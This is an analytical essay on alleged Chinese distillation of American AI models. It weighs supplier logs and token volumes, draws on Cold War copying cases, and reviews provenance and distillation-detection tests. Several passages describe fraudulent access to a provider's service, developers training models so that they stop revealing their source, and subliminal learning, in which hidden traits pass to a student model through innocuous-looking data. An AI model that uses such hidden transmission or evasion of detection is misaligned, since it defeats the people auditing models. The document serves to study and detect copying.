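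Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a harder case. Before releasing it, Zhipu built hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American company's top model, while Claude graded the answers. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its Mythos model at hacking, as Ruberry also reported. The logs therefore recorded Zhipu trying to acquire a skill that its next model turned out to have. Yet Anthropic had seen no Chinese attempt to distil Mythos, and Zhipu had given up on Fable. The ability must have come from the other American model, Zhipu's own work, or both, and the logs cannot show how much each contributed.

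### How large the volume was

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects commentary on the February accusations, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported would contain 160 to 400 billion tokens.

Developers first train a model on a huge body of general text, a stage called pre-training. DeepSeek reported pre-training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table compares that total with the results of applying Lambert's assumption to Anthropic's counts.

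| Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day | Tokens | Share of 14.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million | Before 23 February | Unknown | 160–400 billion | 1–3% |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 10–26% |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 | 230–575 billion | 2–4% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | 120–300 billion | 1–2% |
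| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 34–85 billion | 0.2–0.6% |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | 4–10 billion | Under 0.1% |

Moonshot sent almost twice as many requests as DeepSeek in total, but DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many a day during the two weeks Anthropic measured.

The token figures are rough, and probably too high for long coding sessions. A program that calls a model many times usually resends the whole conversation each time, so many of the tokens would be repeats. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens" is too vague to correct the estimate. Ten billion tokens across Anthropic's 190 million exchanges would average only about 50 per exchange, far too few for the coding and reasoning tasks the companies wanted, so the phrase must mean at least hundreds of billions.

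### Why a small share could matter

Except for Alibaba's, the volumes are tiny compared with a pre-training run. But developers mostly use distilled answers in the next stage, when they fine-tune the model on selected examples, and this needs far less text. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, about 0.14 per cent of DeepSeek's pre-training total. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would fill 8 to 20 sets of that size.

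Quality also matters more at this stage. A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text, but it has seen few long problems worked through carefully from beginning to end. A relatively small number of good examples can teach it to work that way. Lambert thought distillation most useful when a company enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the research-level physics problems in one benchmark. Distillation also saves computing power, since a developer with too few chips to generate its own examples can pay an American company for them.

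Anthropic reported that its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It did not publish the size of the gains.

In February, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. He called Moonshot's and MiniMax's totals substantial, but still did not consider distillation crucial to what the Chinese companies could do. Researchers have found that training on a particular teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. A company therefore has to experiment to find out which answers to use, and that takes absorptive capacity.

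Distillation is even more limited in reinforcement learning, the stage after fine-tuning. The model has to learn from its own attempts at problems, because another model's attempts would strengthen habits it does not have. Producing these attempts uses most of the computing power at this stage, so a company that has copied millions of answers still needs its own chips and software to finish training. Lambert concluded that distillation was becoming less important as developers relied more on reinforcement learning.

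None of these arguments gives an estimate of how much time distillation saved. Anthropic wrote that it let competitors acquire abilities in "a fraction of the time" but gave no figure. In February it also claimed that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on American models. Its counts cannot support that claim, because they measure what its models sent out, not what the Chinese models would have been like without it. Toner told the Senate in April that the importance of distillation was unclear from public information, and that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies kept up. The agencies' word "core" implies that it mattered more than that. Anthropic's September counts were more than ten times its February total, which is a reason to think that distillation mattered more by then, but volume alone cannot show how much it mattered. Researchers can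 use provenance tests to look for traces of the teacher model in the student model.

The logs may become more informative as access shrinks. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted that losing access would be only a temporary setback and would hurt independent start-ups more than large companies with plenty of their own data.

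### Is distillation ordinary practice?

The commerce ministry's main defence is that everyone distils, and the technique is indeed common. American companies distil their own models, and academics train on commercial models' answers without much objection as long as they do not compete with the supplier.

Americans also learn from Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao 2026) listed prominent American developers who had built products on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning it. The same article reported that Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1 per cent of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69 per cent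 in February 2026.

The American reply is that the two cases differ in permission. Moonshot released its weights for others to build on. Anthropic had closed its service to users in China, and it alleges that the companies used fraudulent accounts to gain access. American officials call this theft of intellectual property, while Toner described it more narrowly as a breach of contract that might in some circumstances also count as taking trade secrets.

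This distinction matters to courts and diplomats, but it does not help an analyst estimate a rival's skill. A student model learns the same things from a teacher model's answers whether or not the teacher's owner agreed. If American developers can fine-tune models on Kimi's answers without anyone concluding that they could not have built those models alone, then a Chinese company's use of Claude's answers does not prove dependence either. The amounts used could still differ greatly, and nobody has published comparable counts for American use of Chinese models.

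Everyone who has counted instances of Chinese access to American models has a stake in the result. Anthropic sells models that the Chinese companies are undercutting, and it argued in February that its findings strengthened the case for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. The Chinese companies would lose prestige, and perhaps access to chips, if they admitted the charges. KGB officers and Soviet physicists quarrelled over credit in much the same way, but by then they could publish documents from the side that had received the information.

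### Stolen secrets in court

Model weights, training methods and chip designs are trade secrets, and courts have begun to hear cases about stolen ones.

In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main American law against stealing trade secrets. Toner told the Senate that Ding had systematically taken large volumes of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the specialised chips Google designs for AI.

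A conviction is stronger evidence than a company's count, because the defence can challenge every document and witness. But the law punishes taking a trade secret for someone else's benefit, whether or not anyone uses it, so prosecutors did not have to show that a Chinese company had built anything from Google's files or saved any time.

Convictions are also a poor guide to how much theft occurs. Copying large numbers of files leaves a trail, but Toner pointed out that the most useful secret may be a sentence or two about how to train a model, and that researchers routinely take such knowledge with them when they change jobs. A prosecutor would find such a transfer much harder to prove. In other thefts, no culprit has been publicly identified. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes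 of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Toner did not attribute either theft to China.

The Ding case also involved material that is hard to use. Toner noted that stolen chip designs have little value without access to the most advanced chip factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those.

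## Judging copying from weapons that look or perform alike

Purchase files, stolen documents and account logs record a transfer as it happens. American analysts had no such records for many Soviet and Chinese weapons. They had a weapon that looked like an American one or performed about as well, and sometimes a suspicious date, and had to decide whether the weapon had been copied.

### The Tu-4 bomber

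In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the war, and Washington had refused to supply it to the Soviet Union. Moscow was still neutral in the war against Japan, so it interned the aircraft and never gave them back. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. The Tu-4 that resulted first flew in May 1947.

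Foreign observers learned of the copy that August, when three of the bombers flew over an air show near Moscow, followed by a passenger version with the same wings. The three bombers could have been the interned originals, but the fourth aircraft showed that the Soviets were building their own.

The Tu-4's resemblance to the B-29 was good evidence of copying. The Soviets had B-29s to copy, and no earlier Soviet bomber had pressurised cabins or remotely controlled guns like the B-29's. The two aircraft also shared thousands of details that aerodynamics did not require. According to one story, which may be exaggerated, a Tu-4 even reproduced a stray rivet hole. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared success, because two design teams are unlikely to make the same pointless mistake independently. Researchers who compare AI models look for shared quirks for the same reason.

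Copying the B-29 still took a great deal of work by Soviet industry. Tupolev's engineers took one apart and measured, weighed and drew roughly 100,000 parts. American mills rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in millimetres, so the designers had to choose a new thickness for each piece of skin, trading strength against weight. The finished copy weighed only about one per cent more than the original. Its engines were Soviet, from a family that began with an American engine licensed in the 1930s. The Soviet Union built more than 800 Tu-4s, and in October 1951 one of them dropped the first Soviet atomic bomb released from an aircraft.

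After copying the B-29 as the Tu-4, Tupolev flew two bombers of his own design in 1952, the jet-powered Tu-16 and the long-range Tu-95. The Tu-95 kept the width of the B-29's fuselage, but it had swept wings and could reach the United States and return, which no B-29 based in the Soviet Union could do. These bombers don't fit the 1984 claim in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pattern set by the Tu-4 had "remained the same since then". An analyst who saw the Tu-4 only as a copy would have missed what Soviet factories had learned by making it.

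### Grinding machines and missile accuracy

Missile accuracy is harder to compare than the shape of a bomber, because nobody can photograph it. A missile steers by gyroscopes, spinning wheels that hold a fixed direction while the missile moves around them. Many of these wheels turn on tiny ball bearings. If the bearings are rough, the gyroscope drifts and the warhead misses.

In 1972 the US government licensed the Bryant company of Vermont to export to the Soviet Union grinding machines that could finish miniature bearings very precisely. Two years later the Soviets deployed their first missile with MIRVs, several warheads that can each hit a different target, and many Americans connected the two events. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, an article from the newsletter of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, counted 164 imported machines and called them critically important for missile guidance.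 *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a more cautious report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called it an allegation that the machines gave the Soviets a capability "they would not otherwise have possessed at the time". The CIA's secret estimate *Dependence of Soviet Military Power on Economic Relations With the West* (1981) credited imported machine tools in general with significantly improving the production of miniature bearings for missile guidance.

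Soviet designers began work on the first MIRVed missiles in 1969 and 1970, two or three years before the licences, so the dates do not support the idea that the machines made MIRVs possible. The dates come from Podvig (2008), *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, which reconstructs the missile programmes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official. The papers also give the accuracy that Soviet planners themselves assigned to each missile, stated as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile.

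| Missiles | Development began | Entered service | American estimate of CEP | Soviet figure for CEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-100K (no MIRVs) | 1969 | 1971 | Not given | 960 m |
| First MIRVed missiles | 1969–70 | 1974–75 | 470 m, later 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions | 1976 | 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| R-36M2 | 1983 | 1988 | Not given | 220 m |

Soviet missiles were much less accurate than the Americans believed, so part of the improvement that the grinding machines were supposed to explain never happened. A review by Team B, an outside group set up in 1976, led the Americans to lower their estimate of how far the first Soviet MIRVed missiles would typically miss, which moved it further from the truth.

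An error of this size has a large effect on estimates of what missiles can destroy. If a warhead destroys a missile silo whenever it lands within a distance R, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. With a CEP of 250 metres (meaning half the warheads land within 250 metres of the target), two warheads aimed at one silo have an 86 per cent chance of destroying it. With a CEP of 400 metres, the chance is 54 per cent. In 1981 American intelligence put the expected damage from a two-warhead attack at 75 to 80 per cent and predicted that it would rise to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force barely reached the level estimated for 1981 ten years later.

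The machines could still have helped with the improved versions. Work on those began four years after the licences, and much of the change was in the guidance system. But the Soviet figures show no sudden jump in accuracy. CEP fell by about 10 per cent a year between 1971 and the first MIRVed missiles, and by about 12 per cent a year from then until 1979. This makes a decisive contribution unlikely, though the comparison can't rule out a modest one because it covers so few missiles, of different designs.

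The Soviets may also have been able to buy equally good machines elsewhere. Congress's auditors reviewed the licensing files in GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983). The Commerce Department revoked licences for similar machines in 1961. In 1972 an interagency committee unanimously recommended refusing licences again, although it had evidence that several foreign manufacturers made comparable equipment. The recommendation reached the White House just before President Nixon went to Moscow, and officials reopened the case after he returned. Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold grinding machines to the Soviets. The technician watched American and Swiss machines working side by side and judged them comparable "without reservation". The Defense Department withdrew its objection,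 and nobody asked whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling.

The finding suited the White House, which wanted trade with Moscow. The American manufacturer agreed with the finding, but it wanted the sale. Still, the committee already knew of other suppliers when it voted to refuse the sale, so the White House did not invent them.

GAO found that the reviewing officials expected the machines to relieve Soviet military shortages of precision bearings, which is a smaller claim than the allegation OTA reported. A country with a shortage can already make the product, but not enough of it. More machines would have helped the Soviets equip hundreds of missiles, and they deployed almost 500 missiles with multiple warheads by 1979.

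### Milling machines and quieter submarines

Soviet submarines became much quieter in the late 1970s and the 1980s, which made them harder for the US Navy to track. In 1987 many Americans blamed Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer.

The facts of the sale were not in serious doubt. According to the Christian Science Monitor, it began in 1980, when the Soviets asked for Japanese machines that could cut very quiet propellers. CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western and Japanese export controls, did not allow its members to sell them to the Soviets. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* identified the buyer as Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB. To get around the ban, the companies downgraded four milling machines and described them on the paperwork as boring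 and drilling machines. Kongsberg employees then restored them at a factory in Leningrad. A New York law firm investigating for Toshiba found secret meetings, silenced whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*.

The Pentagon claimed that the machines had helped Soviet submarines escape detection. In June 1987 the US Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, discussed the damage with the Japanese prime minister. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Ends Pacific Tour, Cites Japan's Assurances on Safeguarding Technology* quotes him calling the prime minister's response "very firm and positive", but he would not give details of the countermeasures the two countries planned.

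The Soviets had begun making their submarines quieter well before the $17 million deal of 1983 and 1984. The Victor III, an attack submarine noticeably quieter than its predecessors, entered service in the late 1970s. The Soviets launched the first of the still quieter Akula class in 1984, using a design from the 1970s.

A submarine's noise comes mainly from its pumps, gears and turbines, which shake the hull, and from its propeller, which at higher speeds creates bubbles that collapse loudly, an effect called cavitation. Designers reduce machinery noise by mounting the machinery on vibration-absorbing supports, which they have to plan before building starts. Milling machines make smoother propellers but don't reduce machinery noise. Because a shipyard can replace a propeller, the machines could have helped older submarines as well as new ones after 1984. The navies kept their noise measurements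 secret, so outsiders could not tell how much difference the new propellers made.

Toshiba also argued that the Soviets didn't need its machines, claiming in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for making submarine propellers. The company faced possible sanctions from Congress, so it had a strong motive to say this. Even if it was right, the Soviets evidently thought the new machines were worth $17 million and the risk of exposure.

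*Victor III*, an article in the American foreign-policy magazine *The National Interest*, instead attributed large Soviet naval gains to John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who offered his services at the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967. Walker and a ring that included members of his family sold secrets for nearly two decades. His spying fits the timing better than the Toshiba explanation does, since he had been at it for about ten years when the Victor III submarine appeared.

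But Walker mainly sold the keys to the Navy's cipher machines, which let the Soviets read American messages that could have shown them how easily the Americans were following their submarines. MIT acoustics expert Ira Dyer said in 1987 that the Soviets had long seemed not to care how loud their submarines were, according to The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine*. If Walker's material changed that attitude, his main effect was on Soviet priorities, and Soviet engineers still had to work out how to make the submarines quieter. Klaus Fuchs's report on the hydrogen bomb had a similar effect in 1948.

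### Chinese warheads and the W-88

In the Cox Report, made public in May 1999, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox claimed that China had stolen secret information on seven American nuclear warheads. The most advanced was the W-88, the small, powerful warhead on the Navy's Trident II missiles. The committee said the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own".

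The suspicion began with China's nuclear tests in the 1990s, which suggested to some American analysts that China was developing much smaller warheads. The analysts had no Chinese warhead to examine, so they could only infer that China's designs resembled American ones. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a Chinese document, dated 1988, that contained secret details of the American W-88 warhead. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, though the details were genuine.

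The document was strong evidence that secrets had reached China, and its date fit the committee's account because the tests came afterwards. The committee also cited speed as evidence, since China had moved from 1950s-era weapons to modern ones in "a handful of years", whereas the United States had needed decades and many tests. This is mirror-imaging again, because it uses the American timetable to judge what a rival could do unaided. China started out knowing that compact warheads worked, and it had decades of published physics that the first American designers lacked.

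American intelligence agencies had finished their own damage assessment a month earlier. They agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably accelerated its programme. They did not know whether China had any blueprints, but thought it was more likely to have used the information "to inform their own program" than to replicate American weapons. They wrote that other sources had also contributed, including conferences, publications, declassified documents, press leaks and China's own work, and that the relative contribution of each "cannot be determined". A panel of outside specialists led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the assessment and agreed with it.

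In December 1999 Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation published a longer critique, edited by Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons since the 1950s, wrote the part on warheads. He accepted that China had acquired some secrets, but argued that the committee had not shown how much those secrets had contributed to Chinese weapons. Engineers need to know far more than some of a warhead's features to have a design they can build and trust.

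Similar needs also produce similar warheads. China had been developing a mobile long-range missile since the 1980s, and a missile that travels on a truck cannot carry a heavy warhead. Any country that wants to fit a powerful weapon inside a narrow nose cone has a limited number of ways to do it. In July 1999 the Chinese government said that its scientists had mastered miniaturisation by themselves, but it had as much interest in saying so as the Soviet physicists had in their own account.

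The public record does not show who supplied the W-88 details. Investigators concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with passing secrets to China. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

China's later missile deployments favoured the more cautious assessment. In April 1999 the agencies noted that the stolen information had not yet led China to deploy any new nuclear weapon. The committee had thought that China could deploy its new mobile missile, the DF-31, as soon as 2002, but the Pentagon did not judge it ready for use until 2006. The Pentagon first reported multiple warheads on a Chinese land-based missile in 2015. China may simply have been in no hurry, so the delay does not show that the secrets were useless.

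### Tests for likeness and timing

When analysts suspect that a transfer caused an improvement, they should compare the date of the transfer with the date the rival began the work, not the date the result appeared. American analysts saw Soviet MIRVs two years after the grinding-machine licences, but Soviet designers had started work at least two years before the licences. The transfer may still have helped later, since new machines can improve a weapon that is already in production. The most publicized transfer is also not always the first. John Walker had been selling naval secrets to the Soviets for 13 years when they asked Toshiba for milling machines.

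Analysts then have to separate the features that the task requires from those a designer can choose. The 1984 American estimate on space technology counted GLONASS, the Soviet counterpart of the American GPS navigation satellites, among the systems that owed much to Western ones. Both countries put their satellites about 20,000 kilometres up, but this is weak evidence of copying, because a receiver needs signals from at least four satellites and a modest number at that height can cover the whole Earth. The Soviet plan for 24 satellites in three rings is better evidence, because it matched an early American plan and other arrangements would have worked, including the six rings the Americans later adopted. But each Soviet satellite was designed to broadcast on its own frequency, while the American ones shared theirs, so the Soviets had not simply copied the signal.

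Finished machines can provide more conclusive evidence. According to GAO, staff of an American company toured integrated-circuit factories in Poland in the 1970s and saw equipment identical to American models except for the label. They concluded that a foreign supplier had resold it without permission. The Polish authorities then kept an official American team away from much of the equipment, and a senior Polish official explained that Poland had acquired some of it illegally.

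If the Soviets could have bought Swiss grinding machines, the American licences saved them little or no time, and refusing the licences would have achieved little. Officials deciding on an export licence therefore have good reason to count the Swiss supplier in favour of approval. But Swiss machines are also foreign technology, so their availability does not show that the Soviets could make such machines themselves. Analysts judging home-grown capability should count the Swiss machines as foreign help too, and look for Soviet-made ones.

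## Testing whether one AI model was trained on another

Supplier logs show what left an American company, but a finished model can also carry traces of its training. Outsiders can examine a model for these traces more easily than Cold War analysts could examine Soviet weapons, because anyone can ask a model thousands of questions and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

The traces depend on how the developer copied. A developer who downloads another company's weights and continues training them gets a derived model, which starts as an exact copy and usually keeps a statistical resemblance to the original. In distillation, the developer instead trains a model on the other model's outputs. The two models then have no weights in common, so a test for derived models can miss the connection.

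| Method | What the tester needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model who made it | Answers from the suspect model | Weak hints of either kind of copying |
| Comparing the wording of answers | Answers from both models | Weak hints of either kind of copying |
| Query-only provenance test | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and several unrelated models | Derived models |
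| Tracing a teacher | The suspect's probabilities for each word, an earlier version of it, and the possible teachers' full answers | Distilled models, in favourable conditions |
| Comparing weights | Both models' weights | Derived models |

### Models that give the wrong name

The simplest test is to ask a model who made it. When a user asked Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, its answer seemed to credit OpenAI and included a link to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek attributed this to training data that many companies share. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, questioned 27 models and found that seven misstated their identity. Because those seven had their own output patterns, the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency to produce false statements, rather than to copying.

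That comparison rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which a company puts its own name on ChatGPT. It doesn't rule out distillation, because a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers would also have its own output pattern.

Many AI models sometimes give a wrong name for themselves, but most do so rarely. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, found wrong names in more than a third of 102 models. A larger survey on the same forum, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, put eight short questions in eight languages to each of 190 models. About 60 per cent gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers.

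A model that always gives the same wrong name for itself provides a better clue to what it was trained on than one that gives many. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88 per cent of the time, but it used more than a dozen different ones. When three of Moonshot's Kimi models gave a wrong name, they said Claude in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, which fits Anthropic's records of Moonshot's requests.

However, the American OLMo models called themselves ChatGPT with similar consistency. Some of Anthropic's own models called themselves Qwen when asked in Chinese and DeepSeek when asked in Russian. If a wrong name were proof, Anthropic must have distilled two Chinese competitors. A simpler explanation is that models learn to predict text from a public web full of chatbot conversations, and an assistant that introduces itself in Chinese is quite likely to be DeepSeek. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, almost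 every new assistant named OpenAI as its maker, because the web contained few other examples.

Developers can also remove the clue. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity inside stories and pictures, such as a request to complete a museum label about the model's own creators. They held up to 120 conversations with each of 16 models, and the share of direct wrong answers ranged from zero to 82 per cent. The share fell from 61 to 11 per cent between two versions of Kimi, and from 74 to 14 per cent between Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. Krishna and Jain suspected that the developers had trained the newer versions more firmly in their own identity. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used Claude's transcripts to train both Qwen versions. If so, wrong answers became much rarer while the distillation continued. Krishna and Jain described their results as correlations and did not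 claim to have proved distillation.

### A test that only asks questions

Similar answers are weak evidence that one model was trained on another, because good models give many of the same answers. Two models should agree on the capital of France even if their developers have nothing in common. Specialised models can also agree independently, as two systems for medical diagnosis may do about most patients.

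Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by using prompts that have no obvious right continuation, and by measuring how often unrelated models agree. Their test asks whether a suspect model g is derived from a possible parent f. It works as follows:

1. The tester draws T short random prompts and avoids any with a predictable next word, such as "To be or not to".
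2. The tester records the next token that g, f and a set of unrelated "control" models produce for each prompt.
3. The statistic μ is the share of prompts on which f and g produce the same token. For each control model i, μᵢ is the share on which that control agrees with g.
4. For each control, the null hypothesis is that μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that g is no closer to the possible parent than to that control.
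5. The tester concludes that g is derived from f only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control.

To reject a null hypothesis, the tester uses a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions. In its usual form,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T),

where p is the average of the two shares. Suppose g agrees with f on 45 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 40 per cent. With 500 prompts, z is 1.6. If there were no real difference, a lead this large would turn up by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent limit. With 3,000 prompts, z is 3.9 and the probability is about 0.004 per cent.

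Each extra comparison raises the chance of a fluke, so Nikolić and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter limit as the number of comparisons grows. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten probabilities must be no more than 0.5 per cent and the largest no more than 5 per cent.

Researchers tried the test on two collections of public models. Precision is the share of the test's positive verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of derived models it detected.

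| Prompts per model | Precision, models of 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion parameters | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts catch more derived models but also produce more false accusations. In the example above, a lead of about five points over a control is just enough with 500 prompts, while two points are enough with 3,000. Unrelated models with similar training data can easily differ by two points in how much they resemble the suspect, so a larger sample can detect a real similarity that has an innocent cause. The 5 per cent limit covers only bad luck in the choice of prompts, so more than 5 per cent of accusations may be wrong.

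The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones, which were a more varied group. If the controls are general chatbots, a coding model will look suspiciously close to any other coding model. Most of the models in both collections were derived from another model. If few of them had been, a larger share of the accusations would have been false.

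Others have tried to improve on this design. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises methods that name only the most similar candidate, and proposes a test with statistical guarantees. *Stemma* (2026), which is unrelated to Krishna and Jain's project, describes a test that needs only text from the suspect model but requires the possible parent's next-token probabilities. American companies could run this test with their own models as the possible parent, but outsiders usually could not.

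### Tracing a distilled model's teacher

Distillation is harder to detect because a student keeps its own weights. To test whether it can be detected at all, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained four small models separately on the answers of three known teachers: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Using two sets of questions, mostly mathematical, they produced 24 students and kept the 19 that had improved.

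Their method compares the student with an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. The researchers collect a possible teacher's answers to new questions and measure how improbable each model finds them. Let ℓ be the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token, so that a lower ℓ means a better fit. A teacher's score is

score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(student).

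A high score for a teacher means training moved the student towards that teacher's way of writing. The teacher with the highest average score is the most likely source.

When the true teacher was one of four candidates, this method identified it for all 19 students. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for each of seven models that other people had trained on R1's answers. For the same 19 students, comparing the wording of answers identified the teacher every time when it was Llama, a third of the time when it was Qwen, and never when it was GPT-OSS. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

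In a real dispute, nobody knows whether the true teacher is among the candidates, or whether there was a teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues therefore accused the top-scoring candidate only if its lead over the second was significantly above a threshold on both sets of questions. They counted false accusations by removing the true teacher from the list and checking whether the test then identified another model as the teacher. They did this first with a threshold based on students of all three teachers, then with one based only on students of the two remaining teachers.

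| True teacher | Students | Correctly detected | False accusations, threshold included this teacher | False accusations, threshold left this teacher out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The signal's strength depends mainly on the teacher. GPT-OSS and Qwen write out long chains of reasoning, which leave a clear mark on a student, while Llama left a mark too faint to detect in six of its seven students. Testers probably would not have calibrated the threshold on a new or secret teacher, and without that calibration about a quarter of the verdicts in this experiment would have wrongly named a model as the teacher. A threshold chosen on the laboratory students was right in only 54 per cent of trials on the seven outside models. Recalibrating it on the outside models raised that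 to 93 per cent.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on reasoning text. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method never identified R1. American companies mostly hide or summarise their best models' reasoning, so outsiders cannot run the test well on the teacher models that matter most in the disputes with China. Anthropic or OpenAI could run it with their private records, but others would have to trust the result.

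Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models whose training sources were unknown. They found signs that Alibaba had used DeepSeek-R1's answers to train its QwQ-32B model, which fits the release dates. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of QwQ ranked near the top of the possible sources. R1 also shared o1's tendency to use unusual characters, but so did three Google models that the researchers did not expect to have been trained on o1, though in a much weaker form.

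The third case shows how the method can mislead. The best matches for OpenAI's GPT-OSS were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which would suggest that OpenAI had distilled its Chinese competitors. But the only earlier OpenAI model the researchers could use for comparison was GPT-2 XL, which is years older. All three models could also have learned from OpenAI's o1, which would make them look alike. The researchers called these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped pay for the research and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

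*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the student's weights. It would help when the teacher is closed, but investigators still need to suspect a particular teacher first.

False negatives are likely in all these tests, because a developer may train the model much further after copying or combine several teachers. Rawat and colleagues tested only the simplest case, in which a student learns from a single teacher in the last stage of training. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that no distillation took place.

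### Hidden traits

A teacher model can sometimes pass a trait to a student model through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They then deleted every answer that contained anything but numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

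For one student, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 to 50 per cent. Nobody could find this trait by reading the training data, which would make it a useful fingerprint if the effect didn't depend on details that an investigator wouldn't know. The share fell to about 13 per cent when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. It was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

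Cloud and colleagues also found no effect when the teacher and the student started from different base models. A Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers would be in that position, so hidden traits of this kind are unlikely to reveal the copying.

### Comparing weights

When both models' weights are public, testers can compare them directly. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, sampled a small part of each model's weights and measured four kinds of statistical resemblance. Their tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose makers had documented it. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, though with a sample that size the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3 per cent.

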